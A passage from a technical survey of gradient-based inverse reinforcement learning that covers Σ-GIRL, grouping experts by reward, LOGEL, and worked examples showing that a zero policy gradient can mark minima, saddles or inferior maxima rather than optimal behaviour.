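$$\min_\omega\ \min_{M:\,M\omega=0}\ \mathrm{vec}(\hat M-M)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(\hat M-M).$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ stacks the columns of a matrix into one vector. The objective penalizes corrections to precise entries much more heavily than corrections to noisy ones.

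For fixed $\omega$, the inner problem is a quadratic with $d$ linear constraints, which Lagrange multipliers solve. Let $A$ be the $dq\times d$ matrix that stacks $\omega_1I,\dots,\omega_qI$, so that $A^{\top}\mathrm{vec}(M)=M\omega$. The best correction is

$$\mathrm{vec}(M)=\mathrm{vec}(\hat M)-\Sigma A(A^{\top}\Sigma A)^{-1}\hat M\omega,$$

and substituting it into the objective leaves a problem in $\omega$ alone:

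$$\min_\omega\ (\hat M\omega)^{\top}(A^{\top}\Sigma A)^{-1}(\hat M\omega).$$

The measured gradient $\hat M\omega$ has covariance $A^{\top}\Sigma A/N$. Σ-GIRL thus minimises the gradient's length in standard errors, whereas GIRL minimises its ordinary length.

In the example, the measured gradient has variance $4w^2$ for each parameter. Dividing by this variance turns the expected objective into

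$$\frac{(1-4w)^2}{4w^2}+1,$$

and the minimum is back at $w=0.25$. The noise still contributes to the objective, but its contribution is now the same for all weights. This is true in general, because the expected squared length of $d$ errors, measured in their own standard errors, is always $d$.

The two methods agree when every feature gradient has the same error, and the components of that error are independent with equal variance. Because the weights sum to one, this shared error carries over to $\hat M\omega$ unchanged, whatever the weights are. For a general $\Sigma$ the new objective is not convex, so a descent method may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

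Using standard errors also removes the dependence on units that affected GIRL. Multiplying $\phi_1$ by 10 multiplies both its gradient and its standard error by 10, so Σ-GIRL recovers the same reward up to scale. But when no reward in the family fits, the method can favour a feature because its gradient is poorly measured. For the expert at 1.5, the feature gradients are $-1$ and $-5$. If their errors are independent with variances 0.1 and 10, the squared gradients are 10 and 2.5 times their variances, so Σ-GIRL returns $\omega=(0,1)$, a reward whose best mean is $-1$.

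The size of the minimum helps separate sampling noise from the other causes. If the expert is optimal, the features are complete and the policy parameters are known, $N$ times the minimum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $d-q+1$ degrees of freedom. This approximation also requires a unique solution with positive weights, and $N$ much larger than $dq$. With ten policy parameters and three features, this product would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time from sampling noise alone. A much larger value suggests one of the other three causes but doesn't identify which.

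Ramponi and colleagues also bound the expected error in the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\omega-\omega_E\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac{16\,dq\,\|\Sigma\|_2}{s^2N}}.$$

Here $\|\Sigma\|_2$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, and $s$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the true gradient matrix, which must have rank $q-1$. Quadrupling the number of trajectories halves the bound, but the bound is loose. With $d=10$, $q=3$ and $\|\Sigma\|_2=s^2$, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes 48,000 trajectories. The bound also assumes that $\Sigma$ is known, but in practice it is estimated from the same trajectories. When $dq$ is large compared with $N$, the estimated covariance may not be invertible and must be adjusted with a standard correction.

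Much smaller samples were enough in the experiments. One used a two-dimensional linear-quadratic regulator where the expert's action noise had variance 0.1 in one dimension and 2 in the other. Over 100 runs, Σ-GIRL came closer to the true weights than GIRL and a relative-entropy method. The relative-entropy method also needed a second dataset of random actions. Ramponi and colleagues chose the unequal variances to make the benefit visible, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other problems. In a continuous gridworld with three reward features, Σ-GIRL found almost the exact weights from 30 trajectories. GIRL's weights were also good, but those of the relative-entropy method and CSI led to clearly worse policies.

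### Grouping experts by what they want

Because Σ-GIRL assigns a likelihood to each candidate reward, it can also group experts by reward. The likelihood of an expert's data under weights $\omega$ is proportional to $e^{-D^2/2}$, where $D$ is the distance of the measured gradient from zero in standard errors. Suppose an expert's gradient is 1 standard error from zero under one reward and 3 under another. The data are then $e^4\approx55$ times as likely under the first reward, so if the two rewards were equally probable beforehand, the first has a probability of about 0.98 afterward. If an expert's data are very noisy, the likelihoods are similar and the assignment stays uncertain.

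The rewards are also unknown, so the algorithm uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that each expert belongs to each group, given the current rewards. It then refits each group's reward by minimising the sum of the experts' Σ-GIRL objectives, with each expert weighted by its probability of membership and its number of trajectories. The user has to choose the number of groups.

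Pooling provides more trajectories and can also add new equations, because two experts may pursue the same reward in different ways, so that their gradient matrices rule out different wrong rewards. Ramponi and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with puddles. Some agents walked straight through the puddles, and others avoided them by going either up or down at the start. Σ-GIRL could not recover the right weights from the agent that always went up until it grouped that agent with the one that always went down. It also grouped the agents more accurately than an earlier maximum-likelihood method that solves the forward problem repeatedly. With 100 demonstrations per agent, Σ-GIRL took 1.5 seconds and the earlier method took 93.

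*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reverses the order, grouping trajectories by behaviour before learning any rewards. Simple versions worked well on simulated robots when the behaviours were easy to tell apart and the number of groups was right. They did worse when the behaviours overlapped, and a version that first maps trajectories into a learned space did better. Any method that groups by behaviour alone could still separate the up and down agents in the puddle world, although they have the same reward.

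### Drivers, Twitter accounts and a dam

Researchers have applied Σ-GIRL to human behaviour in three settings. For the first, ten people drove on a three-lane highway in a traffic simulator, each for 50 trajectories of 40 seconds. A low-level controller handled speed and steering, so the drivers' decisions were when to change lanes. Three features penalised leaving the lane to the right unused, changing lanes, and being close to the car in front, which also makes the controller slow down. With four groups, the algorithm found these weights:

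| Drivers in group | Unused right lane | Lane changes | Closeness to car in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

The weights match what the drivers did. The first three kept to the right and overtook slow vehicles, while the next five rarely used the right lane and kept their speed up. If the drivers are instead grouped by their average feature values, two of the fast drivers join the three who kept right. As a check, the researchers trained a new policy on each recovered reward. The drivers in a group generally scored close to the policy trained on their reward, and the other drivers scored poorly. The exception was the group of five, where training failed to find a good policy.

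The covariance estimates behind these results call for some caution. The fitted policy was a neural network with 25 inputs, 8 hidden units and 3 outputs, or about 235 parameters. With three features, the gradient matrix has about 705 entries, and there were only 50 trajectories per driver to estimate how the errors in those entries vary together. The standard correction must therefore have shaped much of the covariance estimate. Putting all the weight on one feature, as for the single driver in the third row, is also a common symptom of badly designed features.

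In the Twitter application, Ramponi and colleagues studied why users retweet. They collected 468,304 tweets from the 5,745 accounts that 14 users followed between November 2018 and January 2019. They could not know which tweets a user saw, so they assumed that each user saw each tweet with probability 0.01. The features were the popularity of a retweeted post, the number of recent retweets and the time since the last one. One of the three groups of users had a weight of 0.78 on popularity, and its four members were a bot, a company and two HR managers.

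The other two groups are harder to interpret. Ramponi and colleagues describe the first as retweeting often and the second as preferring not to, but both groups' rewards favour waiting. The feature for time since the last retweet grows with waiting, and its weight, which cannot be negative, is 0.44 in the first group and 0.65 in the second. The descriptions seem to be based more on the accounts' observed activity than on the weights.

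The third application covered the operator of the dam on Lake Como, in northern Italy, from 1946 to 2010. Releasing water lowers the risk of floods around the lake, while storing it helps farmers downstream in summer. For the whole period, the weights were 0.47 on avoiding floods, 0.34 on meeting water demand and 0.19 on avoiding drought.

The operator's priorities may have changed over 65 years, so the researchers divided the record into consecutive periods, each with its own reward. Their algorithm fits a reward to every possible run of years, solving about 2,000 inverse problems, and then uses dynamic programming to find the best division. With five periods, meeting demand had the largest weight from 1960 to 1988, at 0.47. From 1989 to 2002, flood control had a weight of 0.94. After that, drought had a weight of 0.59 and demand 0.41.

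These changes fit the history of the lake, which had a record flood in 1987 and severe droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. But the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The data suggested four or five periods, and the researchers chose five because that division was the easiest to interpret. They also could not explain why the flood-control period began in 1989 rather than straight after the flood.

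### Choosing the size of the reward class

If features are missing, the obvious remedy is to add more, but a larger reward class can also fit noise. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, add a penalty for the size of the class. Given candidate classes $\mathcal F_1,\mathcal F_2,\dots$, they choose the class and the reward $r$ within it that minimise

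$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell\big(\hat g_i(r)\big)+2R(\mathcal F_j).$$

Here $\hat g_i(r)$ is the expert's policy gradient estimated from trajectory $i$ alone, and $\ell$ is a loss such as the gradient's length. The penalty $R$ is based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the data. For linear rewards with weights on the simplex, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the features' largest sizes, divided by $\sqrt N$. More data therefore allow a larger class, but the penalty also depends on the units of the features.

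Qu and colleagues tested the method on a linear-quadratic regulator with five nested classes of polynomials. The true reward was quadratic in states and actions, and the third class was the smallest to contain it. With 1,000 trajectories, the third class had the lowest total on average over 50 repetitions, and the method only occasionally chose a smaller one.

Their first term averages the losses of single-trajectory gradients, whereas GIRL averages the gradients first and then takes the length. Unless the gradients are averaged first, the errors of different trajectories don't cancel, so the noise bias described above remains however many trajectories there are. If the variance of 4 in that example came from averaging 100 trajectories, a single trajectory would have a variance of 400, and minimising the average squared length of the single-trajectory gradients would put a weight of about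 0.01 on the second feature instead of 0.25. In the regulator, the error in the weights did fall with more trajectories, so the bias may be small there, but it could be a problem with noisier experts.

The method also cannot distinguish a gradient caused by a missing feature from one caused by an imperfect expert. An expert who aims at 1 but lands on 1.5 provides the same evidence for adding a target at 2 as an expert who wants 2.

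### Watching an agent while it learns

An expert may be suboptimal because she is still learning. In that case the changes in her policy are evidence about her reward. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner follows the gradient of her own return:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_tM_t\,\omega.$$

$M_t$ is the gradient matrix at the learner's current parameters and $\alpha_t>0$ is her learning rate. Their algorithm, LOGEL, regresses the observed changes $\Delta_t=\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$ on the feature gradients:

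$$\min_\omega\sum_{t=1}^m\|\Delta_t-\alpha_tM_t\omega\|^2.$$

This is ordinary least squares. If the feature gradients over the $m$ steps are linearly independent, the solution is

$$\hat\omega=\Big(\sum_t\alpha_t^2M_t^{\top}M_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t\alpha_tM_t^{\top}\Delta_t.$$

Suppose that a learner in the two-target example has the weights $(0.75,\,0.25)$, starts at $\theta=0$ and uses a learning rate of 0.1. She moves first to 0.1 and then to 0.18. The feature gradients are $2$ and $-2$ at the start and $1.8$ and $-2.2$ after the first step, so the observer has two equations:

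$$2\omega_1-2\omega_2=1,\qquad 1.8\omega_1-2.2\omega_2=0.8.$$

The only solution is $(0.75,\,0.25)$. Finding it requires no simplex constraint, because the learning rate determines the scale and the direction of movement determines the sign. A learner with the opposite reward would have moved from 0 to $-0.1$.

A zero gradient does not determine the sign of $\omega$. For a gradient learner, however, a step changes the return under $\omega$ by approximately $\omega^{\top}M^{\top}\Delta=\alpha\|M\omega\|^2$, which is positive. Under $-\omega$, the same step would lower the return by that amount. The sign is identifiable even if the learner does not follow the gradient exactly, as long as we can assume that her steps raise the return to first order.

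A learner also visits states that an expert avoids, so these states are missing from the expert's gradient. For example, a novice driver who runs off the track and then corrects her driving shows that the edge is worth avoiding.

If the learning rates are unknown, LOGEL alternates between estimating them and estimating the weights, and it keeps every rate above a small positive constant. This constraint preserves the sign of the weights but not their scale, since doubling the weights and halving the rates gives the same fit. After fixing the scale, $m$ steps with $d$ policy parameters give $md$ equations for $m$ rates and $q-1$ weights. With one policy parameter and two or more features, there are never enough equations to determine the weights, because the learning rate can be adjusted to fit a step of any length. With ten policy parameters and three features, a single step can be enough.

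For known policy parameters and learning rates, Ramponi and colleagues give an error bound that, with its other constants held fixed, is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{dq}{N}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log dq}{m}}+\sqrt{dq}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of trajectories per policy. Observing more learning steps shrinks only the first term in the brackets. With $d=10$ and $q=3$, going from 1 step to 10 lowers the bound by about 17%, while four times as many trajectories per policy halve it. The second term reflects a bias like GIRL's. Noise in the measured feature gradients adds a variance term to the objective, which pulls the weights towards zero.

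In a gridworld with five regions, this bias did not seem to matter. LOGEL recovered the weights either from one step with enough trajectories or from several steps with only 5 trajectories per step. But Ramponi and colleagues normalised the weights before comparing them, which would hide any shrinkage that affected all of them equally.

Learning from a Learner (LfL), an earlier method than LOGEL, assumes that the learner's policy improves steadily and receives a bonus for randomness. With estimated policy parameters, LOGEL recovered the gridworld weights for four kinds of learner, including Q-learning, which does not follow the policy gradient. LfL failed for the gradient learner and needed more steps than LOGEL for two of the others.

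The last tests used two simulated robots, the arm Reacher and the one-legged Hopper, with a learner trained by PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Agents trained on LOGEL's rewards did well in both, though they learned more slowly in Reacher. LfL failed to find an effective reward for Hopper, but LOGEL had an easier task there because it only needed to find weights for two suitable features, the distance moved and the squared action, while LfL had to train a neural network as its reward.

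When the observer sees only trajectories, each $\Delta_t$ is a difference between two cloned policies, and for a slow learner the cloning errors can be larger than the step. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, reduce these errors by cloning one policy from a bundle of $B$ consecutive trajectories. They then train a neural network as the reward, so that it explains the changes from one bundle to the next. They assume that the observer knows the learning rate and that it is small. Let $\epsilon$ be the most that the action probabilities change between consecutive policies, $T$ the length of a trajectory and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. With high probability, the expected squared error of the cloned policy is at most

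$$2c^2+\frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,c+\frac{4}{BT}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

where $c=(B-1)\epsilon$ is the most that the action probabilities can change within a bundle, and a smaller $\delta$ gives a more certain guarantee.

With $\gamma=0.9$, $T=100$ and a logarithmic term equal to 10, the bound for cloning from a single trajectory is 0.2. If $\epsilon=0.0001$, bundles of 10 trajectories lower it to about 0.07, but if $\epsilon=0.001$, no bundle size brings it below 0.2. Bundling therefore helps when the policy changes slowly, but estimating the reward requires visible changes between bundles. Sivakumar and colleagues report good results on simple motion-planning problems, but how well the compromise works on harder ones remains open.

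More recent methods relax other parts of the setting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) still assumes learners that follow noisy gradients and whose changing parameters the observer can see. It uses Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient ascent with added noise, to estimate the reward as a function of those parameters while the learners are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the gradient assumption. It requires only that the learner's average shortfall against the best fixed policy goes to zero, or that her behaviour converges to a policy that chooses better actions with higher probability. This covers many more learners, but a condition on long-run behaviour only weakly constrains any single step, and LOGEL infers the sign and size of the weights from single steps.

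## Why a zero gradient does not show that the expert is optimal

We can infer the direction in which a learner's return rises from her steps, but from an expert who has stopped improving we can infer only that her policy gradient is zero. GIRL accepts any reward under which that gradient is zero. Suboptimal policies can also have zero gradients, so this condition does not identify the expert's reward.

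### The argument and its premises

GIRL's argument starts from the expert's optimality and concludes that the gradient is zero. Suppose that no nearby policy in the class has a higher return than $\theta_E$ under the reward with weights $\omega$. Suppose also that $\theta_E$ lies in the interior of the parameter space, so that a small step in any direction gives another valid policy, and that the return is differentiable at $\theta_E$. Then the gradient $g=\nabla_\theta J(\theta_E,\omega)$ must be zero, because otherwise a short step $\alpha g$ would raise the return by about $\alpha\|g\|^2$.

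An optimal expert can have a nonzero gradient if $\theta_E$ is on the boundary of the parameter space. Suppose the parameter is the probability $p$ of choosing the better of two actions, which return 1 and 0. The expected return is $p$, so the optimal expert has $p=1$, where the derivative is 1. A softmax policy has no such boundary, but $p$ approaches 1 only as the difference between the two actions' logits goes to infinity. At $p=0.99$, the derivative with respect to this difference is $p(1-p)=0.0099$. Swapping the two returns changes only its sign, so the gradient is equally small under the right reward and the wrong one.

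The return can also fail to be differentiable at its maximum. If an expert without action noise receives the reward $-|a-0.5|$, her return is $-|\theta-0.5|$, which has a kink at $\theta=0.5$. Gaussian action noise, which GIRL needs for other reasons, smooths out such kinks.

When the premises do hold, a nonzero gradient shows that the expert is not optimal for the candidate reward, but a zero gradient shows only that the expert may be optimal. Metelli notes in the paper on CR-IRL that when the gradient is zero, the expert may be at a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point. Qu and colleagues also call the zero gradient a necessary condition for optimality, but they then write that minimising a loss on the gradient can identify the real reward.

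Pirotta and Restelli write that when GIRL's objective is convex there are "no problems related to stationary points". That holds for the search over $\omega$, but not for the return as a function of $\theta$. GIRL's objective contains only the slope of the return at $\theta_E$, so it cannot show whether the return peaks there.

Someone who improves by trial and error will hardly ever stop at the worst policy available, or even at a saddle point, so there is good reason to think that the expert is near a maximum of her own reward. This reasoning does not apply to the other rewards in the family, which did not shape her behaviour and may have any kind of stationary point at her policy.

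### Rewards that the expert minimises

In the two-target example, the weights $(0.75,\,0.25)$ made the expert's mean of 0.5 optimal. Now add a third feature that increases with the distance of the action from 0.5:

$$\phi_3=(a-0.5)^2.$$

Its expected value is $(\theta-0.5)^2+\sigma^2$, which has zero derivative at $\theta=0.5$. The gradient matrix is therefore $(1\ \ {-3}\ \ 0)$, and the gradient vanishes for all weights of the form

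$$\omega=(0.75t,\ 0.25t,\ 1-t),\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Under these weights the return is $(1-2t)(\theta-0.5)^2$ plus a constant, and its second derivative is $2-4t$.

| $t$ | Weights | Second derivative | The expert's mean is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.75,\ 0.25,\ 0)$ | $-2$ | the best |
| 0.75 | $(0.5625,\ 0.1875,\ 0.25)$ | $-1$ | the best |
| 0.5 | $(0.375,\ 0.125,\ 0.5)$ | $0$ | as good as any other |
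| 0.25 | $(0.1875,\ 0.0625,\ 0.75)$ | $1$ | the worst |
| 0 | $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ | $2$ | the worst |

GIRL's objective is zero in every row. The simplex constraint, which earlier excluded the sign-reversed weights $(-0.75,\,-0.25)$, does not exclude any of these. It keeps each weight nonnegative but cannot correct a feature that has the wrong sign. An analyst could easily create this situation by including distance from the centre of a lane as a feature without knowing whether the driver likes or dislikes it.

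Favouring sparse weights makes the problem worse here. Among the rewards in the table, the $\ell^{1/2}$ penalty that Pirotta and Restelli used in their experiments is lowest for $(0,0,1)$, which has a single active feature and makes the expert's mean the worst possible. Deleting features whose gradient is zero would fix this example but not a slight variation. With $\phi_3=(a-0.4)^2$, the third feature's gradient is 0.2, and the weights $(0,\ \tfrac1{16},\ \tfrac{15}{16})$ make the total gradient zero. The second derivative is then 1.75, so the expert is again at a minimum, and the penalty is still lower for these weights than for $(0.75,\,0.25,\,0)$.

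At $t=0.5$ the squares and the linear terms cancel, so the reward is $-0.375$ whatever the expert does. The simplex therefore contains a constant reward, even though the three features are linearly independent and none of them is constant. In problems with more policy parameters, noise in the gradient estimates can make such a reward appear to fit better than the true one. With a suitable baseline, the measured gradient of a constant reward is exactly zero on any set of demonstrations, while noise usually makes the measured gradient of the expert's true reward slightly different from zero.

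The expert in this example is Pareto optimal. Any increase in her mean lowers the $\phi_2$ return, and any decrease lowers the $\phi_1$ return, so no other mean is at least as good on all three features. Yet for any $t$ below 0.5, her policy is the worst under the weighted sum. The weights are perpendicular to the Pareto front at her policy, as PGIRL requires, but the front can curve towards higher weighted returns on both sides of it. This did not happen in the original two-target example because both returns were concave in $\theta$, and a weighted sum of concave functions with non-negative weights is concave.

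### Saddles

With two or more policy parameters, a reward can pass a check on each parameter separately and still place the expert at a saddle. Suppose that she chooses two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with independent noise and means $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. One feature penalises effort and the other rewards the two actions for working together:

$$\phi_1=-(a_1^2+a_2^2),\qquad \phi_2=a_1a_2.$$

At $\theta_E=(0,0)$ both feature gradients are zero, so all weights $(w,\,1-w)$ satisfy the first-order condition. The Hessian is

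$$H=\begin{pmatrix}-2w&1-w\\1-w&-2w\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $1-3w$ and $-1-w$. For $w$ above $\tfrac13$ both are negative, and the expert is at a maximum. For $w$ below $\tfrac13$ she is at a saddle.

When $w=0.2$, the diagonal entries are both $-0.4$, so changing either mean alone lowers the return. But raising both means by the same amount $x$ increases the return by $-0.4x^2+0.8x^2=0.4x^2$.

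### A better policy far away

Some rewards pass the test on curvature as well and still have a better policy elsewhere. In the one-state problem with action variance 0.25, consider the reward

$$R(a)=a+\tfrac12a^2-\tfrac23a^3-\tfrac14a^4.$$

Averaging over the noise and differentiating with respect to the mean gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=-(\theta-0.5)(\theta+0.5)(\theta+2).$$

The derivative is zero at $\theta=-2$, $-0.5$ and $0.5$. At $\theta=0.5$ the second derivative is $-2.5$, so an expert there is at a strict local maximum and satisfies both the first-order and the second-order condition. The point $\theta=-0.5$ is a minimum, and $\theta=-2$ is another maximum. Integrating the derivative gives a return of 0.18 at $0.5$ and 0.83 at $-2$, so the expert could earn about 0.65 more by moving to $\theta=-2$.

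GIRL could return this reward. After rescaling, it is a weighted sum of the features $a$, $a^2$, $-a^3$ and $-a^4$ with weights $\tfrac{12}{29}$, $\tfrac{6}{29}$, $\tfrac{8}{29}$ and $\tfrac{3}{29}$, which lie on the simplex. The feature gradients at 0.5 are $1$, $1$, $-1.5$ and $-2$, so their weighted sum is zero.

Whether the recovered reward is wrong depends on how the expert arrived at her policy. If she compared all possible means, this cannot be her reward. If she started near zero and made small improvements, she would have stopped at 0.5 even with this reward, so it should not be rejected because a better policy exists elsewhere. In either case, a new agent trained on the reward may settle at $-2$ and behave nothing like the expert.

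More demonstrations of the same behaviour would not settle the question, because with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the expert takes an action of $-2$ or lower only about three times in ten million. In this example the analyst can at least calculate the return at $-2$ from the reward formula alone. In a problem with several states, she would also need to know which states those actions lead to.

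### Optimal only within the policy class

Even a search over every policy in the class can miss a better one outside it. Suppose that two states, $A$ and $B$, occur equally often. The reward is $-(a-1)^2$ in $A$ and $-(a+1)^2$ in $B$, but the policy uses the same mean $\theta$ in both. Its return is

$$J(\theta)=-\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2-\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2-\sigma^2=-\theta^2-1-\sigma^2.$$

At $\theta=0$, the gradient is zero and the second derivative is $-2$, and no other shared mean gives a higher return. A policy with a separate mean for each state would use 1 in $A$ and $-1$ in $B$, and its return would be higher by 1.

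Calling the expert suboptimal may be unfair if she cannot see which state she is in, since 0 is then the best she can do. Metelli therefore defines optimality relative to the class of policies. A problem remains when the expert sees the state but the analyst's policy class ignores it. Suppose her reward gives a weight of 0.75 to errors in $A$ and 0.25 to errors in $B$, and she aims at 1 in $A$ and at $-1$ in $B$. Fitting a shared mean by behavioural cloning gives 0, where the gradient under her true reward is $0.75-0.25=0.5$. GIRL therefore returns equal weights instead of the true ones. The expert is optimal, but the fitted policy is not hers, so her optimality does not imply that its gradient is zero.

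### Ng and Russell's inequalities

For a finite problem with known dynamics, there is a test that optimal policies pass and all others fail. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives it for rewards that depend only on the state and an expert who takes a known action in each state. Relabel the actions so that the expert always takes $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $R$ be the vector of state rewards. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if

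$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every other action }a,$$

where the inequality holds for each entry of the vector.

The inverse matrix times $R$ is the vector $V$ of expected returns from each state when the expert continues as before. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state be at least as high under her action as under any other. This guarantees that her policy is optimal, because a policy that cannot be improved by changing one action in one state, and then continuing as before, cannot be improved by any larger change. The return as a function of $\theta$ has no such guarantee, so it can have local maxima that are worse than the global maximum.

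Consider a world with two states in which the expert's action always leads to state 2 and the alternative always leads to state 1. Then $V_2-V_1=R_2-R_1$, so the inequalities reduce to $R_2\ge R_1$. The reward $(0,1)$ passes and $(1,0)$ fails. The length of the gradient cannot distinguish these rewards. They add up to a constant, which has zero gradient in a task that never ends, so their gradients are opposite and equally long. If GIRL has one feature for each state and the fitted policy is slightly random, GIRL gives both features equal weight, which makes the reward constant.

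A constant reward also passes Ng and Russell's test, since it makes every policy optimal. Metelli explains in his thesis that replacing "at least" with "greater than" in the test makes the expert's policy the only optimal one and excludes constant rewards, but rewards arbitrarily close to constant still pass. Ng and Russell use a linear program to choose among the remaining rewards. It maximises the gap between the values of the expert's action and the next best action, summed over all states, minus a penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards, with a limit on the size of any one reward.

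The test is much more demanding than a zero gradient. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 300 inequalities, and they cover states the expert never visits. The analyst must also know where the other actions would have led, and demonstrations of a deterministic expert contain no examples of them. In continuous state spaces there are infinitely many inequalities, and a reward that is a weighted sum of a few features may satisfy them only if it is trivial. Ng and Russell therefore check a finite sample of states and allow violations, which count twice as much as gains of the same size.

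### Estimating every feasible reward

Some more recent research estimates the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal, instead of picking one reward. Ng and Russell's inequalities already describe this set implicitly. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), a 2021 paper defined the set explicitly and gave the first upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate it.

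Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that last $H$ steps, with rewards between $-1$ and $1$. A reward is feasible if, in every state and at every step, no action has a positive advantage over the expert's policy. Every such reward has the form that Skalse and colleagues describe, built from a state value $V$ and a penalty $C$, here with separate entries for each step $h$:

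$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)V_{h+1}(s')-C_h(s,a),$$

where $C$ is zero for actions that the expert sometimes takes, and zero or positive for the rest.

If the dynamics and the policy come from data, the estimated set of rewards will differ from the true one. Metelli and colleagues measure the difference by the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a reward in either set and the nearest reward in the other. They prove that this distance is at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. For each state, action and step, they add up the errors in the transition probabilities, add 1 if the estimate is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action, and multiply the total by the number of steps left. The largest result is $\rho$.

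With ten steps and a total transition error of 0.01, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the sets are at most 0.18 apart. A mistake about whether the expert ever takes some action at the first step raises the bound to at least 1.8, close to the largest possible distance of 2. How often she takes the action does not matter, because an optimal expert takes only actions that are among the best.

This is a problem for the randomised policies that gradient methods use. A softmax policy takes every action with some probability, so $C$ is zero everywhere and the formula leaves only shaping terms, under which every policy is equally good. The feasible set of an expert whose policy is a softmax therefore contains no informative reward. Optimality within a class is less strict, since every policy in the class may share the same noise. Another solution is to assume that the expert receives a bonus for randomness, as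 Cao and colleagues do. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a procedure for such experts that estimates the policy from demonstrations and then reconstructs a single reward by least squares.

Estimating the whole set takes a lot of data. Metelli and colleagues assume that the analyst can sample the next state and the expert's action in any situation she likes. Even then, for $n$ states and $k$ actions, the worst case requires on the order of

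$$\frac{H^3nk}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+n\Big)$$

samples to bring the Hausdorff distance below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Doubling the length of the task multiplies this by eight. Sampling all situations equally often achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors, so a cleverer choice of samples can't improve much on the worst case.

Restricting the rewards makes the set smaller but can also make it unstable. Metelli and colleagues show this for rewards that depend only on the state, for rewards that are the same at every step, and for rewards that must separate the expert's actions from worse ones by a fixed margin. In their example with state-only rewards, the expert's action leads to one of two states with almost equal probability. A tiny error in that probability reverses which state must have the higher reward, and the true and estimated sets stay at least 1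 apart however small the error is. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features is also a restriction, so it may also make the set unstable.

With a fixed dataset, the analyst cannot sample the missing situations. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes earlier work that instead estimates an inner set, which contains only feasible rewards, and an outer set, which contains every feasible reward. That work proves that these are the tightest such sets that can be learned from the data.

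An expert who falls slightly short of the optimum needs a different definition. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the analyst has several demonstrators and knows an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far the return of each falls short of the best possible. They normalise returns by a factor of $1-\gamma$ and require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs. A reward is feasible if there is a value function $v$ with

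$$v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)-J_k(r)\ \le\ \epsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator }k,$$

where $J_k(r)$ is the normalised return of demonstrator $k$. The first condition makes $v$ an upper bound on what any policy can achieve, and the second requires each demonstrator to come within $\epsilon_k$ of that bound. All the conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$, so a linear program can check them. They compare each demonstrator with the best policy of all, so a minimum or an inferior local maximum fails if its shortfall is larger than $\epsilon_k$, even though its gradient is zero.

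Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if $\epsilon_k$ is less than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If the earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of her time on other pairs, her shortfall must be below 0.004. This limit is less strict than it looks, because the average reward is only 0.0025 when rewards sum to one over 400 pairs.

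They also bound how much the truly optimal policy can lose under any reward that remains in the set. If one demonstrator's discounted visit frequencies differ from the optimal ones by a total of 0.1, and her $\epsilon_k$ is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.12. On the same scale of rewards, this bound may be too loose to be useful. A second theorem applies even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that every reward that would make the optimal policy look bad is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit.

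Both theorems assume that the stated limits are correct. If a demonstrator is worse than the analyst believes, the true reward may be excluded, and adding demonstrators cannot restore it. Kim and colleagues report that experiments in a gridworld and in fine-tuning a language model agree with the theory, and that their method outperformed the baselines. But a constant reward satisfies the constraints from any number of demonstrators, so their practical algorithm needs an additional rule for choosing an informative reward from the set.

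## How the policy class decides what a zero gradient means

GIRL can treat a minimum, a saddle or an inferior local maximum as the best policy only if the return has such points. For some combinations of policy class and reward, the return has none, so a zero gradient is enough to show that the expert is optimal.

### When every stationary point is a best policy

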